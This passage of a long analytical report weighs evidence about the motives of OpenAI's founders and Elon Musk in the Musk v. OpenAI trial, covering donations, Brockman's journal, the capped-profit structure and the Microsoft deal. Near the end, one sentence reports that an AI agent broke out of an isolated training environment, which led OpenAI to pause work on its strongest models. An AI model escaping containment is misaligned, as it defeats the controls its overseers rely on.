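Musk's promise to make up any shortfall, taken literally, would have cost him another $867 million. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had contributed anywhere near $1 billion. After the judge told him to answer, Musk said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," Bloomberg reported. He added that he had also given his ideas and reputation, and that OpenAI would not exist without him.

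Other sources give different amounts. In his first complaint, Musk said he had contributed more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020, according to Michigan Public (2024). A few days after he filed it, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. The two figures for Musk are consistent, and both predate discovery. The $38 million figure comes from later evidence, including Musk's sworn testimony and the payment records that the judge cited in her ruling, available on FindLaw.

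By the judge's figures, five quarterly donations of $5 million plus $12.7 million in rent come to $37.7 million, roughly Musk's total. He must therefore have made about five such donations, rather than one in every quarter of 2016 and 2017. This fits Newsday (2026), which dates his $38 million from December 2015 to May 2017, although the rent continued until 2020.

It is unclear what the other $6 million was. The early figures may have included non-cash gifts, or counted money differently as it passed through intermediaries, since Musk gave through YC's charity and donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor recommends grants). The lower figure fits OpenAI's accounts slightly better. If Musk gave $38 million of the $133.2 million, others gave about $95 million, which matches "more than $90 million", whereas if he gave more than $44 million, they gave a little under $90 million. Both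 figures for Musk's donations are far below the $100 million he said in 2023 that he had donated.

Musk's share of the donations also depends on the period. His $38 million is about 29% of all donations up to 2020. In January 2026 his lawyers described the same sum as 60% of OpenAI's early seed funding, TechCentral reported. In Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk complains that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions" and that people whose names were on the website had not given anything. All three percentages could be right, because Musk gave most of his money early and other donors gave more later.

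The unpaid pledge is weaker evidence against Musk than OpenAI's lawyers suggested. He set no deadline, and a laboratory with 55 employees in mid-2017 could not have made good use of $1 billion. He testified that he had begun to lose trust in the team around then, which would give any donor a reason to stop giving. But he stopped during the negotiation over control. OpenAI says Reid Hoffman had to cover salaries and operating costs, and Altman testified that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring". Musk thought the laboratory was already losing to Google, yet he was willing to let it run short of money, so the mission did not come first for him at that moment.

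### Personal wealth

The clearest statement about personal gain comes from Brockman and Sutskever. In their email "Honest Thoughts" of 20 September 2017, they admitted letting "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They said they had not challenged Musk over control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?"

Sutskever and Brockman's email is first-hand evidence, and it damaged them. Musk already feared that he was paying for other people's company, and they gave him a reason to think so. But they were also trying to regain Musk's and Altman's trust, and they offered in the same email to give up their shares, so the confession may have helped them. They admitted that the prospect of money had kept them quiet about a danger they believed in. They did not write that money had brought them to OpenAI, which had no shares to offer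 in 2015.

Zilis's notes from three weeks earlier support the admission. She thought each of them wanted a stake somewhat larger than a tenth of Musk's, and wrote that Brockman's instinct was still to divide the shares equally. These are her impressions of a conversation, but she was reporting to Musk privately and had no lawsuit in mind. Brockman also asked in his journal that month what would take him to "$1B".

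Musk replied to "Honest Thoughts" that he would be a fool to go on "providing free funding for you to create a startup". All donations are free funding, so the complaint makes sense only if he thought the others would profit from his gifts. At the trial he said he had felt that they really wanted a for-profit with "as much shareholder ownership as possible" for themselves. His words are first-hand evidence of what he suspected, but not of what the others wanted. He was hardly objecting to private ownership as such, because until that afternoon he had expected to own most of the company. Bloomberg reported that he thought his shares should reflect that he was the largest backer.

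OpenAI has said that Musk wanted those shares to fund a city on Mars. In December 2024, it wrote that he had told the other founders on a call that he "didn't care about equity personally" but needed to accumulate $80 billion for the city. The company repeated this account in its counterclaims and in its January 2026 post. In May 2026, Brockman testified that Musk had said at an intense meeting that he deserved a majority because of his business experience and needed $80 billion for the city, according to Cyprus Mail (2026).

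All four accounts come from one side of the lawsuit, and the earliest dates from seven years after the conversation. They are not independent, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single account. OpenAI's later versions leave out the remark that Musk did not care about equity personally, which makes him sound greedier. No published document from 2017 records the $80 billion figure.

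One contemporary note connects Mars with Musk's money. On 6 November 2017, after speaking to Zilis, Brockman wrote that Musk would of course not risk his own money and was "not going to give up on mars". Brockman then wondered why not, if Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything. The note makes the story more believable, because Brockman was not writing for a court. But it is second-hand, and Musk had an ordinary reason to hesitate, since most of his wealth was in shares of companies he needed to control.

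If Musk did make the remark, he wanted the money for a project rather than for luxury, but the project was unconnected with OpenAI's aim of making AGI benefit humanity. For a stake of 50 to 60% to be worth $80 billion, the company would have had to be worth between $133 billion and $160 billion. In December 2015 Musk had drafted a launch statement that promised research free of any "obligation to generate financial returns", which an owner counting on $80 billion would have found hard to keep.

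Musk's later conduct fits poorly with a simple desire for wealth. When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, he asked Altman to make it explicit that Musk had no financial interest in it, and he declined an offer of shares. By his own estimate he was giving up little, since three months earlier he had put OpenAI's chance of mattering at zero. By October 2022 investors valued the company at $20 billion, and he texted Altman that he had provided "almost all the seed, A and most of B round funding", using the names of investment rounds for charitable gifts. Altman again offered him stock. Musk testified that "it felt like a bribe", according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

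In the same exchange, Altman told Musk, "I personally have no equity and never have." He was trying to calm an angry former partner and had asked Zilis to read his draft, so he chose the point carefully. If the claim is true, it is better evidence than most statements about motive, because a chief executive could normally expect a valuable stake. TechStory also reports that Altman lent OpenAI $3.75 million in its early years and then forgave the whole loan.

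But Altman could gain from OpenAI without owning shares in it. Bloomberg's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* reported that Musk's first complaint cited a 2019 letter of intent for OpenAI to buy $51 million of chips from a start-up in which Altman had invested heavily. The accusation comes from an opponent, and the letter does not show that OpenAI bought the chips. Owning no shares also helped a director keep influence, because under rules OpenAI announced in 2019, only directors with no financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman's lack of equity is therefore good evidence that he was not trying to get rich from OpenAI shares at that time, but it is not evidence that he didn't want control.

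## What changes when Brockman's journal is read at length?

Musk's lawyers used Brockman's private journal as key evidence that OpenAI's founders cared more about getting rich than about benefiting humanity. In a 2017 entry, Brockman asked himself what would take him to "$1B". At the time of the trial he owned almost $30 billion worth of OpenAI shares, while Altman could tell the jury that he owned none. Most readers know the journal from a few short quotations. OpenAI has published longer extracts, which it too chose to help its case, and they change the meaning of some quotations much more than others.

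Brockman has kept the journal since 2010, when he was deciding what to study at college. He types it on a laptop in a style he calls "chain of thought", a term for the step-by-step reasoning of AI models. Musk's lawyers obtained hundreds of pages through discovery and questioned him about them in his deposition. The public learned of the journal only in January 2026, according to Cohen's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Brockman who he had written for, and he answered, "Myself." He said he wrote when he was thinking through decisions or when very important things happened. He stopped writing about OpenAI in the journal in 2023.

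### How the judge used the journal

Gonzalez Rogers quoted the journal in her ruling of 15 January 2026 mainly because of Musk's fraud claim, which he had not yet dropped. In late 2017 and early 2018, Altman and Brockman had told Musk they wanted to keep the nonprofit. OpenAI argued that these were not false statements of fact, and that Musk had already given most of his money by then. But the judge explained in the ruling, available on FindLaw, that in California a promise can be fraudulent if the person making it does not intend to keep it. The journal was therefore important as possible evidence of what Brockman intended when he reassured Musk.

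The judge held that the reassurances concerned "a potential representation of fact", whether OpenAI was a nonprofit and would stay one. She wrote that their timing affected only the damages and the deadline for suing. She left a jury to decide whether Musk had relied on the reassurances and when he should have discovered the alleged fraud. She went no further on Brockman's honesty than to write that his notes "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive.

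Some reporters dropped her caution. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* quotes her as writing that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", leaving out her words "could be read to". The same article reports that Brockman called his commitment to the nonprofit mission "a lie", but he wrote nothing that definite.

### "What will take me to $1B?"

The passage quoted in the ruling begins, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." Brockman asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After an ellipsis where the judge cut text, he wrote that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things": their ability to choose and "the economics".

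Read alone, the question suggests that Brockman's goal was a personal fortune. In the longer passage, money is one of several concerns, along with who would lead the company and who would make its decisions. But the extra lines also strengthen the evidence that money mattered, because poor "economics" was one of the two reasons Brockman gave against accepting Musk's terms.

Press reports disagree about when Brockman wrote this. Atkins's *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (2026) dates it to "just days after" he told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses co-founder on billions in OpenAI trial* (2026) places it during the talks about a for-profit.

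The ruling supports the Daily Journal's version. Gonzalez Rogers dated the entry to September 2017, without giving the day. Musk withdrew his terms for the for-profit on the afternoon of 20 September, and the assurances about the nonprofit followed over the next two days. Brockman was still weighing those terms when he wrote the entry, so he probably wrote it before the assurances. He could conceivably have meant Musk's later demand for a guarantee that he and Sutskever would stay. But he was also asking whether to pick Musk as leader and whether "maybe we could overrule him", which fits the earlier talks much better. Atkins may have confused the entry with one from November, which Brockman did write days after discussing the nonprofit with Musk.

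The order matters because the founders were openly bargaining over shares before 20 September. Under the proposal that gave Musk a bare majority, Brockman's 11% would have been worth $1 billion once the company was worth about $9.1 billion, if it had issued no new shares. When he and Sutskever asked Musk to approve a division of the shares, Musk told them they were "pushing too hard", according to The Verge. Brockman was therefore asking himself about something he was also negotiating with Musk. The question is evidence that he wanted money, but not that he was deceiving anyone. If he had asked it just after telling Musk he would like to continue with the nonprofit, which had no shares to give, it would be strong evidence that he did not mean what he said.

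In his deposition, Brockman said that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that it "definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition*. The Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* reports the narrower explanation he gave the jury. He said he had been at "a fork in the road", where he could accept Musk's terms, or reject them and start another company after Musk left to create his own. He recalled thinking, "If I can reach a billion dollars, I feel I'm good," and said that beyond that he would not have cared which option he took.

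On this account, money would stop affecting Brockman's choice at $1 billion. That is plausible, since he was comparing options in the entry, but it also means money did affect the choice below that point. His deposition answer is more useful because it was against his interest, and it agrees with what he and Sutskever had admitted in "Honest Thoughts".

### The $30 billion stake

At the time of the trial, Brockman owned about 3.5% of a company valued at $852 billion. He had put none of his own money into it, Newsday reported. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contrasted the stake with the promise in OpenAI's founding documents that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", according to The Information. Molo asked why Brockman, if he was "good" with $1 billion, had not donated the other $29 billion to the nonprofit.

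Brockman replied that "blood, sweat and tears" had built OpenAI's value since Musk left, and that the company had created the best-resourced nonprofit in history. OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about $200 billion. Molo repeated the question several times, and the judge said that Brockman "hasn't really answered the question". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Brockman also said there was no sign OpenAI would ever succeed financially when he received his stake in 2018.

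The stake's value in 2026 is weak evidence of what Brockman wanted in 2017, when he could not have counted on anything like it. Molo's question was a better test of his testimony. If money stopped mattering to him at $1 billion, he could have given away much of the rest without losing anything he cared about. He may have wanted to keep the shares for influence over the company, or to donate them later, but he did not give the jury a direct answer.

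A much smaller sum, $100,000, may be more revealing. Brockman mentioned it in an email asking others to donate, but he admitted in his deposition that he never gave it. He made the offer when OpenAI was a nonprofit and a donation could not have bought him shares. He also did not believe that Altman had given the $10 million mentioned in the same email.

### "It was a lie"

By November 2017, Musk was urging the others to bring OpenAI into Tesla, and Brockman and Sutskever were preparing to meet him. Brockman wrote his 6 November entry partly before and partly after the meeting, and it became the most important entry in the case.

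In the text that OpenAI published, Brockman wrote "it was a lie" while deciding what to say next, though the words alone suggest he was confessing to a lie he had already told. He rejected one statement because it might turn out to be false. He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." Musk's lawyers ended their quotation there. In the next line, Brockman wrote what the "statement must be" instead. It would say that they had concerns for now and wanted to see how fundraising went.

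Gonzalez Rogers quoted the three-month condition in her account of the facts but not in her legal analysis, where she wrote that Brockman could not say he was committed because that "would be" a lie. She did not quote his substitute statement at all.

The longer text is still damaging, because Brockman was looking for something true to say that would not reveal what he and Sutskever wanted. After a breakfast with Sutskever, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp". Further down he wrote of Musk, "the true answer is that we want him out." He predicted that if they later turned OpenAI into a for-profit, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him", because they had still wanted a for-profit, "just without him". Musk's lawyers cut "just without him" from their quotation, although the words helped their case.

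Brockman's word "correctly" is hard to read innocently. He expected Musk to accuse them of dishonesty and thought Musk would be right. Careful wording might not have protected Brockman in court, since the judge noted that fraud in California can include concealment as well as false statements.

*Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports Brockman's testimony that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. In September he said he would "like to continue" with the nonprofit, and the following January he said that OpenAI would do its best to remain one. Neither statement was a promise, so the documents support him in a narrow sense.

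Musk also knew that raising money for the nonprofit was an experiment that might fail. In Brockman's notes of the meeting, Musk predicts that donors will "run to the hills" when they see the figure of $10 billion, but encourages the others to try. By Brockman's own account, Musk did not know that the others would have preferred a for-profit without him.

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, was harsher, writing in *What matters (or should matter), at the Musk-OpenAI trial* that Brockman had explained to the jury how he deceived Musk "without a trace of remorse". That may describe Brockman's manner in court, where he said he was not ashamed of anything in the journal, but in the entry itself he wrote that he was "not feeling so great about all of this".

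### "It'd be wrong to steal the non-profit"

Musk's lawyers presented this line as an example of Brockman worrying about "concealing their plans". Read that way, it suggests that he was planning to take the nonprofit from Musk and knew it was wrong.

In the longer text, Brockman is writing after the meeting, which he thought had gone as well as it could. Musk had offered to give new donors any title they liked and to reduce his own. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever now had "a focus, a goal". He added, as "another realization from this", that converting to a B-corp without Musk would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt". He was giving himself a reason not to convert without Musk, apparently because Musk had treated them well. His next remark, that Musk was "really not an idiot", could express respect or a worry that Musk would fight back.

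Just before this passage, Brockman wrote that if the fundraising worked, they would have shown Musk that they could "outperform him even at something he's great at". He wanted to prove himself to Musk, a motive that had little to do with Google, money or the mission, and that neither side had much reason to emphasise.

The line about stealing remains damaging because it gives Brockman's own moral standard for judging OpenAI's creation of a for-profit company without Musk in 2019. Brockman could reply that the situation had changed by then, since Musk had left the board, received the draft terms and turned down an offer of shares.

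His resolve also seems to have weakened quickly. Days after the meeting, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that they had been thinking that "maybe we should flip to a for profit". He did not mention excluding Musk in these lines, and it is unclear whether he wanted the money for OpenAI or for himself. He may have meant the money OpenAI needed for research, since his 6 November entry had recorded Zilis asking how they would raise "the billions" in the nonprofit. Either way, he was reconsidering the for-profit within days of deciding that it would be wrong to convert without Musk.

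### Musk's "essentially philanthropic" remark

In a court filing, Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor", which makes him sound like the defender of the nonprofit. They took the words from notes of a September 2017 call with Brockman and Sutskever. The longer text of that passage is more damaging to Musk.

In the notes, Musk asks "how do we transition from non-profit to something" that would be essentially philanthropic but also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". A C-corp is an ordinary American company. His lawyers had replaced this question about leaving the nonprofit structure with the word "remain". By the end of the call, he had promised to work out the B-corp's details the next day and make it happen as quickly as possible.

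The notes are abbreviated, and they come from the defendants' side. But Musk confirmed their main point that month in a text message that The Verge lists among the trial exhibits. He wrote that he wanted to start setting up the "OpenAI B Corp" because he had promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would.

Gonzalez Rogers repeated the lawyers' version in her ruling. She wrote that Musk had insisted throughout the discussions that OpenAI "remain" a philanthropic endeavour, and she described the facts in that section as undisputed. A reader who relied only on the ruling would misunderstand Musk's position in September 2017.

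However, the fragment was only partly misleading. Musk did want the new company to have a philanthropic purpose, and he said the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". He also called it "absolutely vital" to "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". He may have cared about the purpose or about how the change would look. OpenAI still has a problem, because Musk's support for a for-profit in 2017 does not mean he would have supported whatever for-profit the others later built.

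### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI published its extracts on 16 January 2026, the day after the ruling, and accused Musk of cherry-picking. But it left out the two passages that bear most directly on money: the entry about "making the billions" and the "$1B" question, whose omission Tom's Hardware pointed out.

A less obvious omission comes in the middle of the entry of 6 November. After Brockman's prediction that Musk would correctly accuse them of dishonesty, OpenAI printed "[...]", and its text resumes with Musk's side of the meeting. The ruling quotes a sentence from the same exhibit, missing from OpenAI's version, in which Brockman recorded telling Musk that they "wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". The sentence probably comes from the gap. If so, OpenAI removed Brockman's record of what he and Sutskever told Musk, which readers need to judge whether they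 misled him.

OpenAI also claims more in its commentary than its extracts show. It says that Musk agreed in September to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", in which a nonprofit controls and partly owns a for-profit company. In the call notes, Sutskever mentions keeping the nonprofit alongside a C-corp but finds the idea "less appealing" than a new entity bound to the mission. Musk agrees that the new entity sounds better. Nobody in the notes proposes that the nonprofit should control it.

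The commentary credits only Sutskever with suggesting that the for-profit should be connected to the mission, although Musk had already said it should be essentially philanthropic. It also says that Brockman and Sutskever's preference for a B-corp "was not a secret", and that nobody lied to Musk. Brockman and Sutskever may well have told Musk or his staff that they preferred a B-corp, since all of them had spent September negotiating over one. But that would not explain Brockman's own statement that he and Sutskever had not been honest about still wanting one without Musk.

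OpenAI's explanation of the word "committed" is more persuasive. OpenAI argues that Brockman was referring to Musk's October demand that he and Sutskever "commit" to the nonprofit on Musk's terms, which included more board seats. None of the lines OpenAI printed mention board seats. But Musk had wanted a guarantee from the two men since September, and Brockman's planned statement reads naturally as declining to give one.

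Some of what OpenAI added is useful evidence of motive. Later in the entry, Brockman ranked a B-corp with an appropriate control structure first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to do "our own thing" third. If he and Sutskever had cared mainly about money, they would probably have preferred leaving to staying in a nonprofit, because they could have owned shares in a new company. But leaving would also have been risky, and they might have lost the team, so the ranking does not rule out a strong interest in money. It does suggest that money was not their only priority, though OpenAI chose to publish the list because it suggests this.

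The longer text also records Altman's views. According to the notes, he told the others before the breakfast that he cared most about "optimum output" and keeping them both motivated. If they would not be happy with the nonprofit, he said, they should "figure out the b-corp". He said his own views were weakly held, and he preferred to keep Musk involved. Less than seven weeks earlier, he had told Musk that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. He may have been sincere both times, but he was evidently less attached to the nonprofit than he had let Musk believe.

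### Is a journal more candid than an email?

There is good reason to trust the journal more than the emails. Brockman had nobody to recruit, reassure or bargain with when he wrote it, and he did not know how events would turn out. He had little to gain from admitting to himself that Musk would be right to call him dishonest. The journal also helps us interpret the emails. Brockman wrote in September that he would like to continue with the nonprofit, but the journal shows that in November this was only his second choice.

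Someone writing in a journal can try out an idea and drop it, without committing to it as the sender of an email does. Cohen mentions a list that Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, wrote for himself with a warning that it contained "random probably bad ideas". Many lines in Brockman's journal may deserve a similar warning. Brockman noted that Sutskever had only "some pref for b-corp" and could be happy in the nonprofit, but the conclusion after breakfast was that they "truly" wanted the B-corp. Quoting just one of those lines would misstate how settled their views were.

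Brockman also wrote mainly when he faced hard decisions, so his doubts and quarrels probably take up more of the journal than they did of his working life. He wasn't writing entirely without an audience in mind, since he was already imagining the story Musk would tell about him. Writing that a plan would be "morally bankrupt" may have let him feel better about himself without giving up the plan.

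The journal is therefore better evidence of what Brockman was considering than of what he had decided. An entry deserves more weight if he repeated the point to others or acted on it. His interest in money qualifies because he also admitted it to Musk and Altman in September 2017 and later under oath, though all three admissions, including the journal's, are his own. His wish to have Musk "out" is a weaker guide to what he would do, since he and Sutskever decided that autumn not to remove Musk from the board.

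## Do the founders' later actions fit the motives they stated?

The founders' actions after Musk left the board in February 2018 can be compared with what they had written before. As with the earlier decisions, the most informative actions are those in which a founder gave up money, power or his lead over a rival.

The comparison can also mislead because a founder might have sincerely wanted a nonprofit in 2015 and changed his mind by 2019. Circumstances changed as training AI became far more expensive, ChatGPT made OpenAI valuable and new competitors appeared. Boards and investors influenced many decisions, so a company's conduct isn't always evidence of what its founders wanted. From February 2024, both sides knew a court might examine their actions.

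### The promise to stop competing

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles, that Altman sent Musk on 2 April 2018. In it OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that would "unduly concentrate power" and to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with good values if it came close to building AGI first. The second promise would typically take effect when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

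Concern for the mission is the obvious reason to make such a promise, since a company that mainly wanted to win, or to make its owners rich, would not want to be bound by it. But the promise demanded little of OpenAI in 2018, when nobody was close to AGI, and it probably helped recruit researchers who worried about safety. OpenAI would also decide "case by case" how to apply it. Given what the founders had written about DeepMind, their main rival, they might never have accepted that it qualified. In the same draft they insisted that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", which they could have wanted as much to beat rivals as to serve the mission.

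Musk replied within an hour, "Sounds fine." He was accepting a plan to publish less research in future, which weakens his later complaint that OpenAI had abandoned openness. He was not approving a for-profit company, because the draft mentioned a need for "substantial resources" but no investors.

OpenAI has since stopped repeating its promise to give way to another project. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the mission in the same words but left the promise out. He wrote that OpenAI would be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", yet did not explain this omission. Euronews (2026) contrasts the Charter's "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity with the newer document's emphasis on society adapting to each advance in AI.

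Altman did write that OpenAI might need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which would let it cooperate while still competing. He could argue that stepping aside for one laboratory makes less sense when several are strong, and that it would concentrate power in the winner. One would expect a company that wants to keep competing to leave out the promise to step aside, but the omission does not prove that the promise was insincere eight years earlier.

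### Returns of up to 100 times

Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI LP in March 2019. It gave the founders' reason for not setting up an ordinary company: "we were afraid that doing so would mean giving up our mission." Instead, they capped the returns of investors and employees. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they had invested, and the nonprofit would own anything above that. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

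All four motives could have led the founders to create a company that could raise billions. Only the cap on returns helps to distinguish between these motives, because people who mainly wanted to get rich would have had little reason to limit their own returns. But the cap was generous, at 100 times the investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion, and a 1% chance of reaching the cap would have let that investor break even on average.

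The cap would therefore have cost investors and staff something only if OpenAI became enormously successful. The founders publicly expected that it might, since the draft included a prediction of "orders of magnitude more value" than the company would owe investors and staff. If the founders believed this, they were giving up most of a potential fortune, but they were giving up almost nothing if they hoped only for an ordinary success.

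The capped-profit company is poor evidence that the founders had betrayed the mission by 2019. Even Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that there was "nothing wrong with a nonprofit having a for-profit subsidiary" as long as it advanced the mission, ABC7 News reported. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer and one of OpenAI's experts, testified that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries, according to Local News Matters.

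### Microsoft and the end of the cap

When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI said that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". Instead, it would license some of its technology to Microsoft. Willison (2026), a software developer who traced the deal's history, notes an unusual clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

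The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft fits the founders' stated fear of one company controlling AGI. It also gave OpenAI a strong position in later negotiations, so a purely commercial motive could explain it too. The clause appears to have ended in April 2026. By then OpenAI had long been selling products, and the clause was less important as a safeguard because Microsoft had lost its exclusive licence.

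At the trial, Molo called Microsoft's later investment the "game-changer" that broke OpenAI's commitments. He also cited Satya Nadella's remark, made around the time of Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, that Microsoft was above, below and around OpenAI. Microsoft's lawyer replied that Nadella meant support for OpenAI and for Microsoft's own customers, Courthouse News reported. Even on that reading, OpenAI had become heavily dependent on one of the world's largest companies. Accepting that dependence is easier to reconcile with mainly wanting to beat Google than with mainly fearing concentrated power.

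In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26%, and Microsoft received 27%, according to The Next Web. If a first-round investment of $10 million had grown to $5 billion, the investor would have received $1 billion under the 2019 rules and the nonprofit $4 billion. With uncapped shares, the investor would keep all $5 billion.

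Removing the profit cap is the hardest of OpenAI's decisions after 2018 to explain by the mission alone. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became hugely valuable, and the company dropped it when that was happening. A desire for money would explain this, at least for investors and staff with shares, including Brockman, whose stake was worth almost $30 billion by the trial. It explains Altman's conduct less well, because he told the jury he had no shares.

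OpenAI argues that it could not have raised enough money for its mission under the old terms. It later raised $122 billion from Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others, so investors valued the new terms, but they might also have accepted a high cap on their returns. The Foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring. Hemel testified that most of the charities he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than the Foundation has over the business.

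Formal control may not amount to much in practice. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among several trial witnesses who described concerns about his truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Altman's return fits a desire for control, but it also fits a belief that OpenAI would collapse without him, since nearly all its employees had threatened to leave.

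Altman's lack of shares in OpenAI does not remove every financial conflict either. OpenAI had promised in its Charter to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and other stakeholders. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers pointed to OpenAI's dealings with three companies in which Altman has a financial stake, the payments company Stripe, the chip company Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Altman had also chaired Helion's board until recently. These deals could have been good for OpenAI, and they don't prove that Altman arranged them for his own profit.

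### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman returned to the question of who would control AGI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that AI should give people more power over their own lives, and that this was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it could surpass people. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

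Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of capability limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman want shared rules partly so that cautious companies do not fall behind. In 2018 OpenAI had promised to stop competing under certain conditions even if no other company did, whereas its leaders now want every company to accept the same restraint.

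People who cared about the mission would have good reason to propose this, and a collective agreement may be more realistic than one company making the sacrifice alone. But a company worried about its rivals would also like a rule that slows them down. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared Altman's warning to a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, because Altman runs one of the companies building the technology.

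OpenAI's conduct two months earlier is better evidence than the proposal. In September, by its own account, the company stopped work on its strongest models when an AI agent broke out of an isolated training environment. Constantin quotes it as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Rivalry alone would not lead a company to pause, but an escape also creates legal and commercial risks, so a business with no special mission might have paused too.

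### Musk's silence, then "bait and switch"

Musk's farewell meeting with OpenAI's staff in February 2018 is early evidence of how he ranked speed and safety. Joshua Achiam, who had recently joined OpenAI and is now its chief futurist, testified that Musk was unhappy with its progress against DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. Members of the safety staff asked whether this would start a race to AGI. Achiam called such a race an "unsafe proposition", and Musk, by his account, called him a "jackass". Achiam's colleagues later gave him a trophy commemorating the insult.

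If Achiam's account is accurate, Musk was willing to risk the kind of race he later said he feared. But one angry word to a young employee is limited evidence of his considered views, and Achiam was testifying for a company in which he had held shares worth more than $10 million. Musk could also have believed that leaving Google unopposed was more dangerous than a race.

Musk's response to the capped-profit company was mild. Three weeks after he approved the Charter, Zilis told him that OpenAI planned to sell equity with "a fixed maximum return" through a subsidiary. There is no published objection from him. In March 2019, he asked OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest, which OpenAI describes as his "only feedback" on the announcement. *OpenAI Email Archives* shows that he sent this request with a Bloomberg article about the new company, five days after Altman had sent him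 the draft, so he may not have read the draft.

A donor deeply attached to the nonprofit would probably have protested. Musk behaved more like someone who had lost interest, which is unsurprising because three months earlier he had put OpenAI's chance of mattering at zero. Molo defended Musk by saying he was busy and had no reason to study the terms of a company he did not want to invest in. That is believable, but it also implies that Musk was not watching the charity's mission very closely.

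Musk refused shares in OpenAI, which fits poorly with a simple desire for wealth. His refusal also counts against a desire for influence over the company, unless he thought the stake on offer was too small to give him any. If he already doubted the company's direction, he may have refused because owning part of it would have made those doubts harder to express.

In October 2022, Musk wrote to Altman that he was "disturbed" by OpenAI's $20 billion valuation. He listed his early funding and concluded, "This is a bait and switch." He didn't mention safety, openness, or the danger of one company controlling AGI. He may have thought others were profiting from his donation, or he may have regretted missing out on a valuable company.

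When Altman sent Zilis a screenshot of Musk's message and asked for advice, she replied that it was "unclear what the actual issue is". She suggested three possibilities: Musk had no stock, OpenAI still used the name he had funded, or he disagreed with its direction. She knew Musk well and was not trying to persuade a jury, so her uncertainty is a good reason not to read too much into his message.

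Altman's answer, which he showed her first, began "I agree this feels bad". He argued that OpenAI had needed too much capital to keep its old structure and that the cap preserved a way to "give the AGI to humanity". The board could also cancel all equity if safety required it. OpenAI removed the cap three years later. Altman may have believed in it in 2022, but his argument is now a poor defence of what OpenAI became.

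### xAI and the pause letter

Musk registered his AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Thirteen days later he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI argues that it alone had a system at that level, so the letter amounted to a demand that only OpenAI stop. Robertson (2026), who covered Musk's cross-examination live, reports that Musk signed the letter shortly before he incorporated xAI, but the registration document that OpenAI published shows the opposite order.

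Musk had expressed a fear of AI for years, and signing the letter was consistent with it. Signing also suited a new competitor that needed time to catch up. He had already registered xAI when he signed, which strengthens the second explanation, but other people with no AI company to promote signed too.

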